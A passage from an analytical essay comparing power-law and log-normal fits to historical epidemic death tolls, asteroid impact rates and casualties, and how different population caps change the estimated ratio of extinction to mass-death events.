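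Marani and colleagues used a longer list from a shorter period, with 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. The death toll is known for 182 of them. Another 108 are known only to have killed fewer than 10,000 people, and for the remaining 105 the sources give dates but no death toll. Outbreaks of the same disease that overlapped in time were counted as one epidemic. The researchers wanted to see how epidemics behave without medical intervention, so they left out ongoing epidemics and those that vaccines or drugs had ended, which is why the list stops in 1945.

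A single curve fits the intensity of these epidemics, meaning the share of humanity killed per year, over a nearly 10,000-fold range. The curve becomes a power law, with α of about 0.71, for epidemics intense enough to kill roughly 240,000 or more people a year at today's population. The fit held after random changes of up to 50 percent in each recorded intensity.

The shape of this curve seemed stable over three and a half centuries, but the number of epidemics varied from about 0.4 to 3.6 a year. Marani and colleagues combined the fixed curve with the outbreak rate of each period to estimate how often an extreme epidemic should occur. In the 2021 version of their paper, they estimated that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza would recur about every 400 years at the outbreak rates of 2000–2019. This figure was wrong, and the journal published a *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity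 and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023). The paper's data release, *A Global Epidemics Dataset (1500-2020)* (2021), now includes revised code that fixes an error.

| Estimate | As first published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Years between epidemics as intense as 1918, at outbreak rates of 2000–2019 | 400 | 879 |
| The same, at the outbreak rates of 1918 | 91 | 181 |
| Years between epidemics as intense as COVID-19 was with control measures | 59 | 129 |
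| Years between epidemics as intense as COVID-19 might have been without them | 209 | 523 |
| Chance of the last of these within a 100-year lifetime | 38% | 17% |

The corrected paper still gives the old figure of 38 percent in its summary box. The exponent did not change, because the error affected the estimate of how often extreme epidemics occur but not the relative frequency of large and small ones.

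### Corral's objection

Corral reanalyzed Cirillo and Taleb's data and found that a log-normal fits all 72 epidemics well, from 1,000 deaths upward. A power law fits acceptably only above about 33,000 deaths, a range that includes 43 of the epidemics and gives an α of 0.34. Corral had made the main points a few months earlier in a short comment, *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020).

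The exponent also rises with the threshold, from 0.34 to 0.45 at a threshold of 360,000 deaths and to more than 1 at the highest thresholds, where only a handful of epidemics are left. A true power law has the same exponent at every threshold, apart from random error, whereas a power law fitted to log-normal data has an exponent that rises with the threshold.

Corral checked whether Cirillo and Taleb's evidence could distinguish a power law from a log-normal by generating artificial sets of 72 epidemics from the fitted log-normal and applying the same tests. The artificial data looked just like the real data. For example, one test tracks the largest epidemic's share of all deaths as more epidemics are added. This share should shrink toward zero if the average is finite. It does not in the real data, but it did not get close to zero in the artificial data either, although a log-normal has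 a finite average. With so few epidemics and such unequal sizes, the decline is too slow to see.

A formal comparison gave a similar result. The log-normal was not significantly better than the simpler power law for the 21 largest epidemics, but it was for longer lists. This doesn't show that the extreme tail is a power law, because the artificial log-normal data also contained a stretch of large events, averaging 23 events, that could pass for one.

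Corral also objects to a standard estimator of ξ that Cirillo and Taleb used alongside their main fit. Its formula assumes a power law and always returns a positive number, so a positive result is not evidence that the tail is a power law.

The list has large gaps. Its only epidemic between 737 and 1485 is the Black Death, but it has about one every two years after 2000. Corral found that it omits ten epidemics in Spain alone, between 1283 and 1800, that killed more than 10,000 people. He repeated the analysis on the 50 epidemics that began between 1485 and 2000, when the record is more even, and got nearly the same exponent, 0.33. So the result doesn't depend on the Black Death, but the shorter list may also have gaps.

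COVID-19 shows how much a single entry can change. When Cirillo and Taleb compiled their list in April 2020, they recorded 133,500 COVID-19 deaths, which is below their threshold. About 72 weeks into the pandemic, Marani and colleagues counted 3.5 million, which would make COVID-19 the ninth-deadliest epidemic on the list.

A log-normal distribution is not much more reassuring than a power law. The fitted curves give the chance that an epidemic on the list reaches a given size.

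| Curve fitted to the 72 epidemics | Chance of at least 137.5 million deaths, the toll of the Black Death | Chance of at least 1 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Corral's power law above 33,000 deaths, α = 0.34 | 1 in 29 | 1 in 58 |
| Corral's power law above 360,000 deaths, α = 0.45 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 120 |
| Cirillo and Taleb's curve, α = 0.62 | 1 in 74 | 1 in 250 |
| Corral's log-normal | 1 in 80 | 1 in 390 |

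One epidemic in 72 reached the size of the Black Death, which agrees best with the last two curves. Those two differ by less than a factor of two at a billion deaths, although only one is a power law. The curves in the first and third rows are both power laws, yet they differ by a factor of four. Over this range, the choice of exponent matters more than the choice between a power law and a log-normal. These figures are not forecasts, because the list misses many small epidemics and most of it predates modern medicine.

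In a later paper, *Moments of undersampled distributions*, Corral (2024) argues that the data are missing the important part of the tail. He kept α at 0.62 and tried different assumptions about how the power law ends as tolls approach the world's population. The average toll of an epidemic that kills more than 200,000 people then ranged from 2.7 to 29.9 million, compared with 14 million in the record. Most of the curves differ noticeably only above about a billion deaths, and he puts the chance that a list of 72 epidemics includes one that large at about 1 percent. He concludes that estimating the average is pointless because the result depends on the chosen model.

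The 1 percent is probably too low. It assumes that the power law with α = 0.62 starts at 1,000 deaths, whereas Cirillo and Taleb fitted it only above 200,000. Their curve implies a chance of about one in four. But fewer than a billion people were alive until around 1800, so such an event was impossible for much of the period the list covers. Even if the list did contain one, a single observation would not determine the shape of the tail, so Corral's conclusion about the average still holds.

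### Outbreaks since 1960

Wheatley and Sornette studied more recent and much smaller events. From a database of 1,368 outbreaks between 1900 and 2015, they took the 168 since 1960 that killed more than 300 people and estimated α = 1.05, with a standard error of 0.08. By this estimate, modern outbreaks appear to have a much thinner tail than historical ones.

They then asked whether the great epidemics of the past belong to the same distribution. They counted 13 events with more than 10,000 deaths between 1900 and 1960 and only one since. They concluded that the largest of the older epidemics are "dragon kings", Sornette's term for extreme events that are too large to fit the power law that smaller events follow and that have a separate cause. They described one such cause for the 1918 influenza. Recruits at a crowded army camp in Kansas fell ill, troopships carried the virus to Europe, and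 wartime governments suppressed the news, so the disease spread for months without preventive measures.

This is convincing for the 1918 pandemic. If sizes follow a power law with α = 1.05 from 300 deaths upward, the chance that a sample of 168 outbreaks includes one with at least 50 million deaths is about 1 in 1,800. It is much less convincing for the smallest of the supposed outliers, the 1947 cholera outbreak in Egypt, which killed 10,276 people. Wheatley and Sornette's test also classifies it as a clear outlier, but their power law implies about four outbreaks at least that large among 168.

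The count of one large event since 1960 is also hard to accept. The influenza pandemic of 1968 killed more than a million people and that of 2009 more than 150,000, and Wheatley and Sornette themselves added both to the data. They don't mention adding HIV/AIDS, the deadliest epidemic of the period, which has some 30 million deaths on Cirillo and Taleb's list. Wheatley and Sornette's exponent reasonably describes ordinary outbreaks within single countries, but it is a doubtful guide to pandemics because the database mostly leaves them out.

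### Why the exponents differ

| Fit | Period | Measure of size | Epidemics fitted | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corral, above 33,000 deaths | 429 BC to 2020 | Deaths | 43 | 0.34 ± 0.05 |
| Corral, above 360,000 deaths | 429 BC to 2020 | Deaths | 21 | 0.45 ± 0.10 |
| Cirillo and Taleb | 429 BC to 2020 | Deaths | 25 | 0.62 ± 0.20 |
| Marani and colleagues | 1600 to 1945 | Share of humanity killed per year | 151 | 0.71 |
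| Wheatley and Sornette | 1960 to 2015 | Deaths | 168 | 1.05 ± 0.08 |

The first three rows come from the same data, so they differ because of method. Corral fits a pure power law, which has a single slope. Cirillo and Taleb fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a curve that starts shallow and approaches its final slope only at large sizes. With their parameters, the slope is 0.17 at the threshold of 200,000 deaths, 0.40 at a million and 0.59 at 10 million. Their exponent of 0.62 therefore describes the largest epidemics, while Corral's lower figures average over everything above the threshold. The two analyses agree more closely than their exponents do, and both find that the slope steepens with size.

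How either of them compares with Marani and colleagues depends on how epidemic size is measured. Dividing deaths by world population changes the exponent little, since Corral got 0.35 after doing so. Dividing by duration can change it more. Large epidemics tend to last longer, so counting deaths per year brings their sizes closer to those of small ones and raises the exponent. If duration grew as the 0.2 power of the death toll, for example, an exponent of 0.57 for deaths would become 0.71 for deaths per year.

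The period a dataset covers affects the exponent because both diseases and record keeping have changed. Old chronicles record the great plagues but omit minor outbreaks, which makes epidemic sizes look more unequal than they were and lowers the exponent. Of the 17 epidemics on Cirillo and Taleb's list with fewer than 10,000 deaths, only 2 are in the older half of the list. A modern database includes outbreaks with a few hundred deaths. The gap between the exponents of 0.34 and 1.05 is therefore partly due to differences in record keeping, partly due to leaving out pandemics, and probably partly due to real progress against disease. The available data do not show how much each contributes.

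### Medicine, travel and new diseases

These exponents apply to future pandemics only if new epidemics grow and stop as old ones did. In the model of random stopping, sanitation, vaccines and drugs raise the stopping rate, which raises α and makes giant epidemics rarer. Wheatley and Sornette credit sanitation, vaccines and antibiotics with largely eradicating the kinds of epidemic that killed the most people before 1960. Even without drugs or vaccines, control measures can greatly reduce deaths. Marani and colleagues cite modeling that suggests COVID-19 would have killed up to eight times as many people in some countries if it had spread freely.

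Travel, by contrast, speeds up growth, which lowers α, and connects populations that used to be separate. In the sixth century, a plague could devastate the Mediterranean but had no way to reach the Americas. The Spanish later brought smallpox across the Atlantic, and it killed an estimated 5 to 8 million people in Mexico in 1520. No population of that size is as isolated today, so a highly contagious disease can now reach nearly everyone in a single epidemic.

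When new diseases appear more often, epidemics of every size become more frequent. Marani and colleagues cite evidence that the rate at which new diseases appear rose significantly between 1940 and 2000, with environmental change as a major cause. If that rate tripled, their corrected model would give an epidemic as intense as 1918 every 292 years instead of every 879. These estimates combine the outbreak rate since 2000 with a range of sizes taken from before 1945. They assume that today's outbreaks run their course without modern medicine, so they are probably too pessimistic for diseases that doctors can treat.

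Extrapolating beyond the largest recorded epidemics is even riskier. In an early conference abstract, Marani and colleagues estimated that a pandemic killing most of the world's population would occur about once in 12,000 years or less, if a vaccine or treatment took a year to arrive. That estimate predates the correction and extends the curve to an intensity about a hundred times that of the 1918 epidemic, the most intense in the data. Historical records cannot show whether the curve continues that far, especially for engineered pathogens.

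### Where the deaths are, whichever curve is right

Epidemic sizes are very unequal whether or not any of these fits is right. The Black Death, the sixth-century Plague of Justinian and the 1918 influenza account for nearly three quarters of all deaths on Cirillo and Taleb's list. Their tolls are uncertain by a factor of two or more, but even if all three were halved, they would still make up more than half of the total. A list of 72 epidemics with many gaps between them can't establish whether the sizes follow a strict power law.

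The choice between a log-normal and a power law matters less for expected deaths than one might think, because most of those deaths come from epidemics larger than any on record under both Corral's log-normal fits and a power law with α below 1. A log-normal eventually becomes steep enough that larger epidemics contribute less to expected deaths, but with Corral's parameters for the full list this happens only at around 14 billion deaths, which is more than the number of people alive. With the parameters for 1485 to 2000, it happens at around 1 billion.

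The choice between the historical and modern records matters more. If future pandemics have the exponent of about 1 that Wheatley and Sornette found for recent outbreaks, epidemics of every size contribute about equally to expected deaths, and moderate ones deserve as much attention as extreme ones. If they instead follow the fits to historical epidemics, the extreme ones matter far more. COVID-19 is a reason not to rely too much on the modern exponent. Under a power law with α = 1.05, only about 1 in 18,000 outbreaks that kill at least 300 people would kill 3.5 million or more, but such an outbreak occurred within five years of the end of the data.

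## How asteroid sizes translate into deaths

Records of past epidemics are patchy, but astronomers can count asteroids before they hit. From these counts, they know roughly how often an asteroid 1 km wide strikes the Earth, although none has done so in recorded history. They are much less sure how many people it would kill, and deaths do not rise in proportion to an asteroid's size.

### Why small asteroids outnumber large ones

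Most asteroids are fragments of larger ones. Bodies in the belt between Mars and Jupiter collide and break, and the pieces keep colliding and breaking down to dust. If this cascade works the same way at every scale, the sizes follow a power law. In 1969 the physicist J. S. Dohnanyi worked out its exponent.

Suppose that the number of asteroids wider than D falls as D^−b. Each has a mass proportional to D³, so the total mass of asteroids of about that size is proportional to D^(3−b). An asteroid breaks when something at least a certain fraction of its own size hits it. The number of such projectiles is proportional to D^−b and the target's cross-section to D², so the chance that a given asteroid breaks in a given year is proportional to D^(2−b). Multiplying the two gives the mass that breaks up each year:

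mass broken per year ∝ D^(3−b) · D^(2−b) = D^(5−2b)

In a steady state, mass must move down the cascade at the same rate at every size, or it would pile up somewhere. The exponent 5 − 2b must therefore be zero, so b = 2.5. This makes asteroids twice as wide about 5.7 times rarer.

Asteroid sizes do not follow a single power law, partly because asteroids of different sizes are not equally strong. *Apophis source population and Earth encounter frequency of Apophis-like bodies* (Brož, Binzel and colleagues, 2026) explains that bodies smaller than a kilometer are weak and that collisions have depleted them. The paper therefore uses a detailed collision model for small sizes instead of extending a power law.

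The other reason is that the asteroids that come near the Earth are not an even sample of the belt. An asteroid has to drift into a zone where the planets' gravity can redirect it toward us, and some groups are much closer to such zones than others. Brož and colleagues estimate how many of a group's asteroids are near the Earth by multiplying the number in the belt by the ratio of their average lifetime near the Earth to their average lifetime in the belt. The Flora family, the debris of one ancient collision, has about 21,000 members wider than 420 m. They last about 340 million years in the belt and 10 million near the Earth, so about 610 should be near the Earth now. The Vesta family has more members above that size, about 27,000, but supplies fewer than 140.

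### How often asteroids hit the Earth

Near-Earth objects are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them near the Earth. Stokes, Barbee and colleagues (2017), in *Update to Determine the Feasibility of Enhancing the Search and Characterization*, a report for NASA, estimated their total number partly from how often surveys spot objects that astronomers already know about. If nearly every large object the surveys spot is already known, few large ones are left to find. An average near-Earth object has a 1 in 600 million chance of hitting the Earth in a given year, and multiplying this by the number of objects gives the impact rate. The National Research Council's *Risk Analysis* (2010) gives similar intervals between impacts.

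| Diameter | Approximate energy, megatons of TNT | Near-Earth objects at least this wide | Years between impacts, Stokes and colleagues | Years between impacts, National Research Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 10 | 230,000 | 2,600 | 2,000 |
| 140 m | 300 | 25,000 | 24,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 km | 100,000 | 934 | 650,000 | 700,000 |
| 10 km | 100 million | 4 | 150 million | 100 million |

The summary of the NASA report gives an average interval of about 1,000 years between impacts by 50 m asteroids, but the report's detailed figures imply 2,600 years. The interval for 10 km asteroids is rough because it is based on a handful of objects.

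Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) give a newer, higher estimate of the impact rate for 140 m asteroids in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*. They simulated 5 million objects for 150 years, and three hit the Earth, which implies an impact about every 11,000 years, or a 0.6 percent chance in a lifetime of 71 years. One more hit would have changed the interval to about 8,000 years, and one fewer to about 17,000, so the result is compatible with two other recent studies they cite, which both imply about 25,000 years.

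Simulated and observed impact rates differ for very small objects. In *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. II*, Cheng and Scolnic (2026) found that rates inferred from fireballs and from the low-frequency sound of explosions in the atmosphere were 2 to 21 times higher than their simulated rate for objects wider than 10 m. They suspect that comets explain some of the gap. The gap matters little for deaths, because objects that small usually explode too high to hurt anyone.

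### From diameter to energy

Energy grows with the cube of diameter, so if the number of asteroids above diameter D falls as D^−b, the number above energy E falls as E^(−b/3). For fireballs, Cheng and Scolnic use b = 2.7, which gives an energy exponent of 0.90. Doubling the diameter multiplies the energy by 8 and makes impacts 6.5 times rarer (2^2.7 = 8^0.9 ≈ 6.5).

The value of b depends on asteroid size. Stokes and colleagues used 3.2 below 70 m, 1.6 from 70 m to 1.5 km, and 2.75 above 1.5 km. The matching energy exponents are 1.07, 0.53 and 0.92. Hanson's figure of about 1 for the energy of impacts is reasonable for the smallest and largest asteroids but much too high for those in between, where a tenfold increase in energy makes impacts only 3.4 times rarer.

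### From energy to deaths

Wherever deaths are proportional to D^c, the same conversion gives an α for deaths of b/c. The radius of a blast grows with the cube root of its energy, and so in proportion to the asteroid's diameter. The damaged area therefore grows with the diameter squared, and c would be 2 if deaths depended only on that area. In practice c changes several times, because asteroids of different sizes kill in different ways.

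Stokes and colleagues simulated nearly 60 million impacts, varying the asteroid's speed, angle, density, strength and point of impact. In their model, a stony asteroid breaks apart once the air pressure on its front exceeds its strength, and the fragments break again as they fall. Small stony asteroids release most of their energy high in the atmosphere. Serious damage on the ground starts at a width of about 50 to 60 m, because stony asteroids of that size get much lower before they explode. About 5 percent of asteroids are made of iron, and these can do damage at smaller sizes.

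The best-known airburst occurred in 1908 near the Podkamennaya Tunguska River in Siberia. It flattened at least 2,000 square kilometers of forest and left no known crater. The National Research Council estimates that the object was perhaps 30 to 50 m across. Such an explosion over a large city would be a disaster, but cities cover very little of the Earth. In an earlier NASA model that the council describes, 75 percent of impacts killed nobody because they hit the ocean or uninhabited land. Asteroids have caused no significant loss of life in recorded history.

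Most small impacts would cause few or no casualties, so the average toll comes from the few that would cause many. In the 2017 model, the average for a 50 m asteroid is about 400 casualties. The model counts everyone within the area of severe blast or burns as a casualty, so it probably overstates deaths.

Asteroids a few hundred meters wide can devastate a region or, if they land in the ocean, cause a tsunami. Estimates of the tsunami danger have fallen. An airburst over water barely moves the sea, and only about 1 percent of the energy that reaches the surface goes into waves. Stokes and colleagues assume 1.5 percent and ignore harbors and shallow water that would weaken the waves. Even so, they expect tsunamis to cause only about 3 of the 2,500 casualties a year from all impacts, though the worst cases exceed a million casualties.

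Above a certain size, the main danger is global cooling and famine rather than the blast. Debris, dust and soot from fires can darken the sky around the world, cool the climate and ruin harvests, so people starve even on other continents. The National Research Council assumes that this starts at 1.5 km, but it calls that choice cautious and cites work that puts the threshold at 2 to 3 km. In the 2017 model, some of these effects start at smaller sizes, and half of all 1 km asteroids cause at least some deaths this way.

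There may be no exact size threshold for global catastrophe. Boslough (2019), in *Uncertainty and Risk at the Catastrophe Threshold*, points out that an asteroid that falls into a deep ocean basin could do little global harm, while one of the same size that hits elsewhere could start sooty firestorms or release large amounts of greenhouse gas.

The figures from the 2017 report show how these changes affect the exponent.

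| Increase in diameter | Impacts become rarer by a factor of | Average casualties per impact | Casualties rise by a factor of | Implied α for deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 200 m | 19 | 400 to 136,000 | 340 | 0.5 |
| 200 to 400 m | 2.7 | 136,000 to 275,000 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 400 m to 1 km | 4.9 | 275,000 to 111 million | 400 | 0.27 |
| 1 to 10 km | 230 | 111 million to 4.8 billion | 43 | 1.4 |

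Deaths rise steeply between 50 and 200 m, as asteroids start to reach the lower atmosphere, and again between 400 m and 1 km, as climate effects set in. Above a few kilometers they level off, since deaths cannot exceed the world population. The exponent crosses 1 three times, so no single power law describes deaths from asteroids, even though power laws describe asteroid sizes fairly well. These values use the average number of deaths at each size. Accounting for the large differences between impacts of the same size would smooth out some of the bends in the curve.

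### Does only a narrow band of sizes kill a tenth of humanity?

Someone could argue that asteroids are an all-or-nothing risk if only a narrow range of sizes kills about a tenth of humanity and every larger asteroid kills everyone. The larger sizes have no upper limit, so an impact that kills everyone might seem more likely than one that kills a tenth.

But larger asteroids are rarer, and above 1.5 km they become rarer quickly. If asteroids wider than D₁ kill at least a tenth of humanity and those wider than D₂ kill everyone, the extinction ratio is (D₂/D₁)^−b. With b = 2.75:

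| Width that kills a tenth | Width that kills everyone | Impacts in between for each one that kills everyone | Extinction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 km | 10 km | 183 | 0.5% |
| 3 km | 10 km | 26 | 4% |
| 3 km | 5 km | 3 | 25% |
| 1.5 km | 1.9 km | 1 | 50% |

The first row uses thresholds from the National Research Council's model, in which a 1.5 km asteroid kills 10 percent of humanity and any asteroid wider than 10 km kills everyone. Extinction would be the more likely outcome only if the asteroid that kills everyone were less than 1.3 times as wide as the one that kills a tenth, with only about twice the energy. Nothing in the damage models suggests such a sudden jump in deaths.

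The result is similar if we count only impacts that kill around a tenth of humanity. Stokes and colleagues' central estimates are that 10 to 20 percent of people die at impact energies corresponding to asteroids about 1.8 to 2.3 km wide. Asteroids in this range are about 80 times more common than those wider than 11.6 km, the largest size the estimates cover, at which 90 percent of people die.

The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that an asteroid must be 10 km wide to kill everyone. If 5 km were enough, one catastrophic impact in four could cause extinction. Boslough argues against a threshold that low because asteroids 5 km wide hit about every 30 million years and mass extinctions are rarer, so most of these impacts cannot have caused one. His argument is not conclusive, because one species can die out without a mass extinction. Boslough does expect a 5 km asteroid to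 kill billions of people.

Estimates of how many people a 10 km asteroid would kill are largely guesswork. An asteroid about that size hit what is now Mexico some 65 million years ago and very likely killed off the dinosaurs. It filled the air with dust and debris and caused a winter that lasted years. Perhaps 30 percent of the genera of marine animals disappeared, but many species survived. Unlike those animals, people have stored food and can plan, but they also depend on harvests that would fail. Of the two main models, the National Research Council's assumes that everyone dies above 10 km, while the 2017 model gives an average of 4.8 billion casualties. Neither figure is based on a study of how survivors would feed themselves.

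### Expected deaths before the surveys

Before astronomers began to search systematically, asteroids were expected to kill more than 1,000 people a year on average, according to the National Research Council. The 2017 NASA report puts this average at about 2,500. The average is taken over many years with no deaths and a very rare year with an enormous number.

The higher figure is hard to reconcile with other numbers in the same report. Multiplying the report's impact rate for each asteroid size by the average casualties for that size, then adding the results, gives only about 1,200.

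| Diameter | Expected casualties a year, as published | Impact rate times average casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 km | 210 | 90 |
| 1 to 2 km | 1,760 | 450 |
| 2 to 10 km | 520 | 670 |
| Total | About 2,500 | About 1,200 |

The difference probably arose when Stokes and colleagues grouped their simulated asteroid sizes into wider classes, which they say affects the results. Either way, more than 90% of the expected casualties come from asteroids wider than 1 km, which hit less than once every 500,000 years.

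### How finding asteroids lowers the risk

An asteroid survey lowers the assessed risk of an impact without changing any asteroid's path. Until astronomers know an object's orbit, they have to treat it as a random draw from the whole population. Once they know the orbit, they can calculate whether the object will hit Earth. The orbit is nearly always safe, and they can then remove the object from the pool of possible impactors. If the orbit isn't safe, they have a chance to act.

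Brož and colleagues take the asteroid Apophis to be about 420 m wide. Objects in orbits like that of Apophis have about a 19 percent chance of eventually hitting the Earth, over a typical lifetime of 30 million years. But after two decades of tracking, astronomers have ruled out an impact by Apophis for the next few centuries, so it adds nothing to the present risk. It will pass the Earth safely in April 2029.

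NASA's first goal was to find 90 percent of the near-Earth objects wider than 1 km. When surveys had found about 85 percent, the National Research Council put the remaining risk at 91 deaths a year. *Minority Opinion* (Boslough 2010), by a member of one of the Council's panels, called this an upper bound because it assumed that a 1.5 km asteroid could cause a global catastrophe. The best estimate of that threshold was 3 km, which takes eight times the energy. Astronomers had already found every near-Earth object above 3 km except for comets on very long orbits, so on the best estimate the chance of an asteroid causing a global catastrophe this century was zero. With the 1.5 km threshold, it was 0.0005 percent. About half of the 91 deaths depended on which threshold was used.

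The 2017 report projected a remaining risk of 180 casualties a year by 2023, twice the earlier figure, even though surveys had found more asteroids in the meantime. Mathias, Wheeler and colleagues ran the underlying model. *Ensemble Risk Assessment in Support of the 2016 NEO Science Definition Team* (2017), their paper, attributes 170 of these casualties to global effects, 10 to impacts on land and fewer than 1 to tsunamis. The increase therefore depends heavily on the assumption that asteroids of around 1 km can disrupt the climate. Multiplying the impact rates of the objects still undiscovered in 2017 by the average casualties gives only about 70 a year. The remaining risk is probably in the tens or low hundreds of casualties a year, and lower still if Boslough is right about the threshold.

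Surveys find the largest objects first because they are the brightest, so large objects make up a smaller share of the undiscovered population than of the whole. By 2017 surveys had found 93 to 94 percent of objects wider than 1 km but less than 1 percent of those around 55 m. About 1 in 26 of all objects wider than 126 m is also wider than 1 km, but among those still undiscovered in 2017 the share was only about 1 in 270. Over this range, the power-law exponent b is 1.6 for the whole population and 2.7 for the undiscovered part. The largest undiscovered object was probably about 3 km wide.

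Asteroid surveys change the risk of a huge disaster much more than the risk of a moderate one. Stokes and colleagues found that surveys hardly affect the annual chance of an impact with at least 10,000 casualties. For impacts with a million or more, the chance from the full asteroid population is about 100 times the chance from those that would remain undiscovered after a thorough search for smaller objects. Boslough considers the current risk from 10 km asteroids to be zero, since astronomers would already have found one on a collision course.

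Congress next told NASA to find 90 percent of objects wider than 140 m by 2020, but the search is well behind schedule. By January 2025 astronomers had found 11,186, according to Nugent and colleagues. Nobody knows the exact total, but the three estimates they cite put the share found at 38, 47 and 55 percent. If none of the known objects is on course to hit Earth, the chance of an impact that large in the near future is lower than the natural rate by about the same percentage.

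Among the largest objects, comets from the outer solar system are the main gap in surveys, which cannot catalog them in advance. They account for only about 1 percent of the natural risk, but their share of the remaining risk grows as surveys find the asteroids. They also leave little time to respond. Astronomers discovered Comet Hyakutake only two months before it passed the Earth in 1996. If it had been on a collision course, the calculated chance of an impact would not have reached 50 percent until the last 20 days.

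### Deflecting an asteroid

With enough warning, it may be possible to prevent an impact altogether. NASA's DART mission crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid's moon, which is about 150 m wide. Nugent and colleagues report that the crash changed the moon's speed by 2.6 mm per second and its orbital period by 33 minutes. The same change in an asteroid's speed around the Sun would also change how long each orbit takes, so over many orbits its position would shift by roughly 250 km a year. The Earth is about 12,700 km wide, so a push this small has to come years or decades before the impact.

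Whether there is that much warning depends on the asteroid's size. In a simulation described by the National Research Council, a ten-year survey found about 90 percent of the objects wider than 140 m that would hit within 50 years, usually a decade or more before impact. More than a tenth of the objects wider than 50 m hit before anyone had discovered them, and for many others the danger became clear only weeks or months ahead. That leaves too little time to deflect an asteroid but enough to evacuate the area.

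## From mass death to extinction

Astronomers know roughly how often a 10 km asteroid hits the Earth, so the main uncertainty is how many people it would kill. For epidemics and wars, the frequency of the largest events is also unknown. The only way to estimate it from past records is to extend a fitted curve, and a power law extended far enough gives some probability to a toll of 80 billion, when only about 8 billion people are alive. How researchers interpret these impossible tolls can change the estimated chance of extinction by a factor of more than 10,000, and past disasters provide almost no evidence for choosing an interpretation.

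### How far the records reach

How far the worst recorded epidemic was from causing extinction depends on how we measure it. By Cirillo and Taleb's central estimate, the Black Death killed 137.5 million people. That is only 1.8 percent of the 2020 population of 7.7 billion, but it was 35 percent of the people alive at the time, equivalent to about 2.7 billion deaths in 2020. Extinction depends on how many people survive, and about 250 million survived the Black Death, even though a 35 percent toll seems close to the maximum possible, the whole population. To reduce humanity to a thousand people, it would have had to kill all but one in 250,000 of those survivors.

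The review *Extinction of the human species* argues that any route to extinction requires events that have been very improbable historically or have no precedent. A power law fitted to past events therefore needs an extra assumption about what happens near the cap.

### Three ways to treat the cap

Let T be the world population and D the number of people an event actually kills. Let S be its nominal toll, the number of deaths the power law would give if the population were unlimited. The three methods below differ in how they calculate D from S.

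The same example for all of them uses α = 0.62, Cirillo and Taleb's exponent for epidemics, a population of 7.7 billion, and an extinction threshold of fewer than 1,000 survivors. That threshold is a guess. Hanson uses 100 people living close together, because groups of about 70 seem to have colonized Polynesia and the Americas, but he thinks many thousands might be needed if the survivors were scattered.

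In each case, we find the nominal toll at which a tenth of humanity dies and the nominal toll at which humanity goes extinct. If the second is r times the first, the extinction ratio is r^−α.

**Hard cap.** Deaths equal the nominal toll until nobody is left:

D = min(S, T)

Hanson's printed formula takes the larger of the two numbers, which is evidently a slip, because every event would then kill at least the whole population. An event kills a tenth of humanity at S = 770 million and everyone at S = 7.7 billion, so r = 10 and the extinction ratio is 10^−0.62, or 24 percent.

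**Soft cap.** Hanson's alternative is

1/D = 1/S + 1/T

For small events, the number of deaths, D, is almost equal to the event's strength, S. Half of humanity dies when S equals the total population, T, and 90 percent dies when S is nine times T. The number of survivors is T²/(S + T), so once few people are left, cutting their number tenfold takes an event about ten times stronger. A tenth of humanity dies at S = T/9, or 856 million, and only 1,000 people survive at S ≈ T²/1,000, or about 59 million billion. The ratio of these two strengths, r, is about 69 million, which gives an extinction ratio of 0.0014 percent, or 1 in 73,000.

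**Logarithmic cap.** Cirillo and Taleb's transformation, which they used to correct the average toll of epidemics, gives a third answer. Leaving out their small lower bound, it is

S = −T · ln(1 − D/T)

The number of survivors is then T · e^(−S/T), so each additional 7.7 billion of nominal toll kills 63 percent of the people still alive. A tenth of humanity dies at S = 0.105T, or 811 million, and 1,000 people are left at S = 15.9T, or 122 billion. So r is about 150, and the extinction ratio is 4.5 percent.

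These formulas correspond to different assumptions about people. Under the hard cap, people differ little in how well they can resist a disaster, so killing the last billion takes no more additional strength than killing the first billion. Under the logarithmic cap, everyone faces the same independent risk of death, so the survivors were just lucky, and another disaster of the same strength would kill the same share of them. Under the soft cap, people differ in how vulnerable they are, so the survivors are tougher than the dead. Hanson's formula follows exactly if each person's risk is proportional to their vulnerability, and vulnerability is exponentially distributed across the population.

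Cirillo and Taleb chose their formula because it barely changes small death tolls and moves the upper limit to infinity, which lets standard methods for fat tails apply. They did not propose it as a theory of who survives, so the 4.5 percent is an illustration and not their estimate of the risk.

Researchers cannot tell from past epidemics which formula is right. For an event that kills 137.5 million of 7.7 billion people, the nominal tolls are 137.5 million under the hard cap, 138.7 million under the logarithmic one and 140 million under the soft one. Estimates of the Black Death's toll differ by more than a factor of two, so a 2 percent difference is too small to detect.

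The exponent also matters, and matters most when the cap is soft. The table shows the results of the same steps for the lowest and highest exponents from the epidemic fits, with 0.62 between them.

| α | Extinction ratio, hard cap | Logarithmic cap | Soft cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 46% | 18% | 0.2% |
| 0.62 | 24% | 4.5% | 0.0014% |
| 1.05 | 9% | 0.5% | 0.0000006% |

### A power law can look nearly all-or-nothing

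With a hard cap, a danger can produce disasters of every size, but the largest ones usually kill everyone. In the example with α = 0.62, 24 percent of the events that kill at least a tenth of humanity kill everyone. The share rises to 65 percent for events that kill at least half and 94 percent for those that kill at least nine tenths. Extinction accounts for about half of the expected deaths from all events that kill at least a tenth.

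This happens because the hard cap counts every nominal toll above 7.7 billion as extinction, and the combined probability of those tolls is large when the exponent is low. The contrast between power laws and all-or-nothing risks is therefore less sharp than it first appears. Two dangers could have identical records up to 100 million deaths, yet one could have an extinction ratio thousands of times higher than the other's.

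Hanson's own example uses wars, with α = 0.41. Under the hard cap, he puts the chance of an event that kills everyone at roughly 1 in 1,000 a year. Under the soft cap, that chance falls below 1 in 3 million, and the chance of an event that leaves fewer than 100 people is 1 in 500,000. The two soft-cap figures are consistent with each other, but with the 2007 population they imply a hard-cap rate of about 1 in 300. The 1 in 1,000 figure is therefore rough, though the threefold discrepancy is small compared with the difference between the hard-cap and soft-cap estimates.

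### What makes a cap soft

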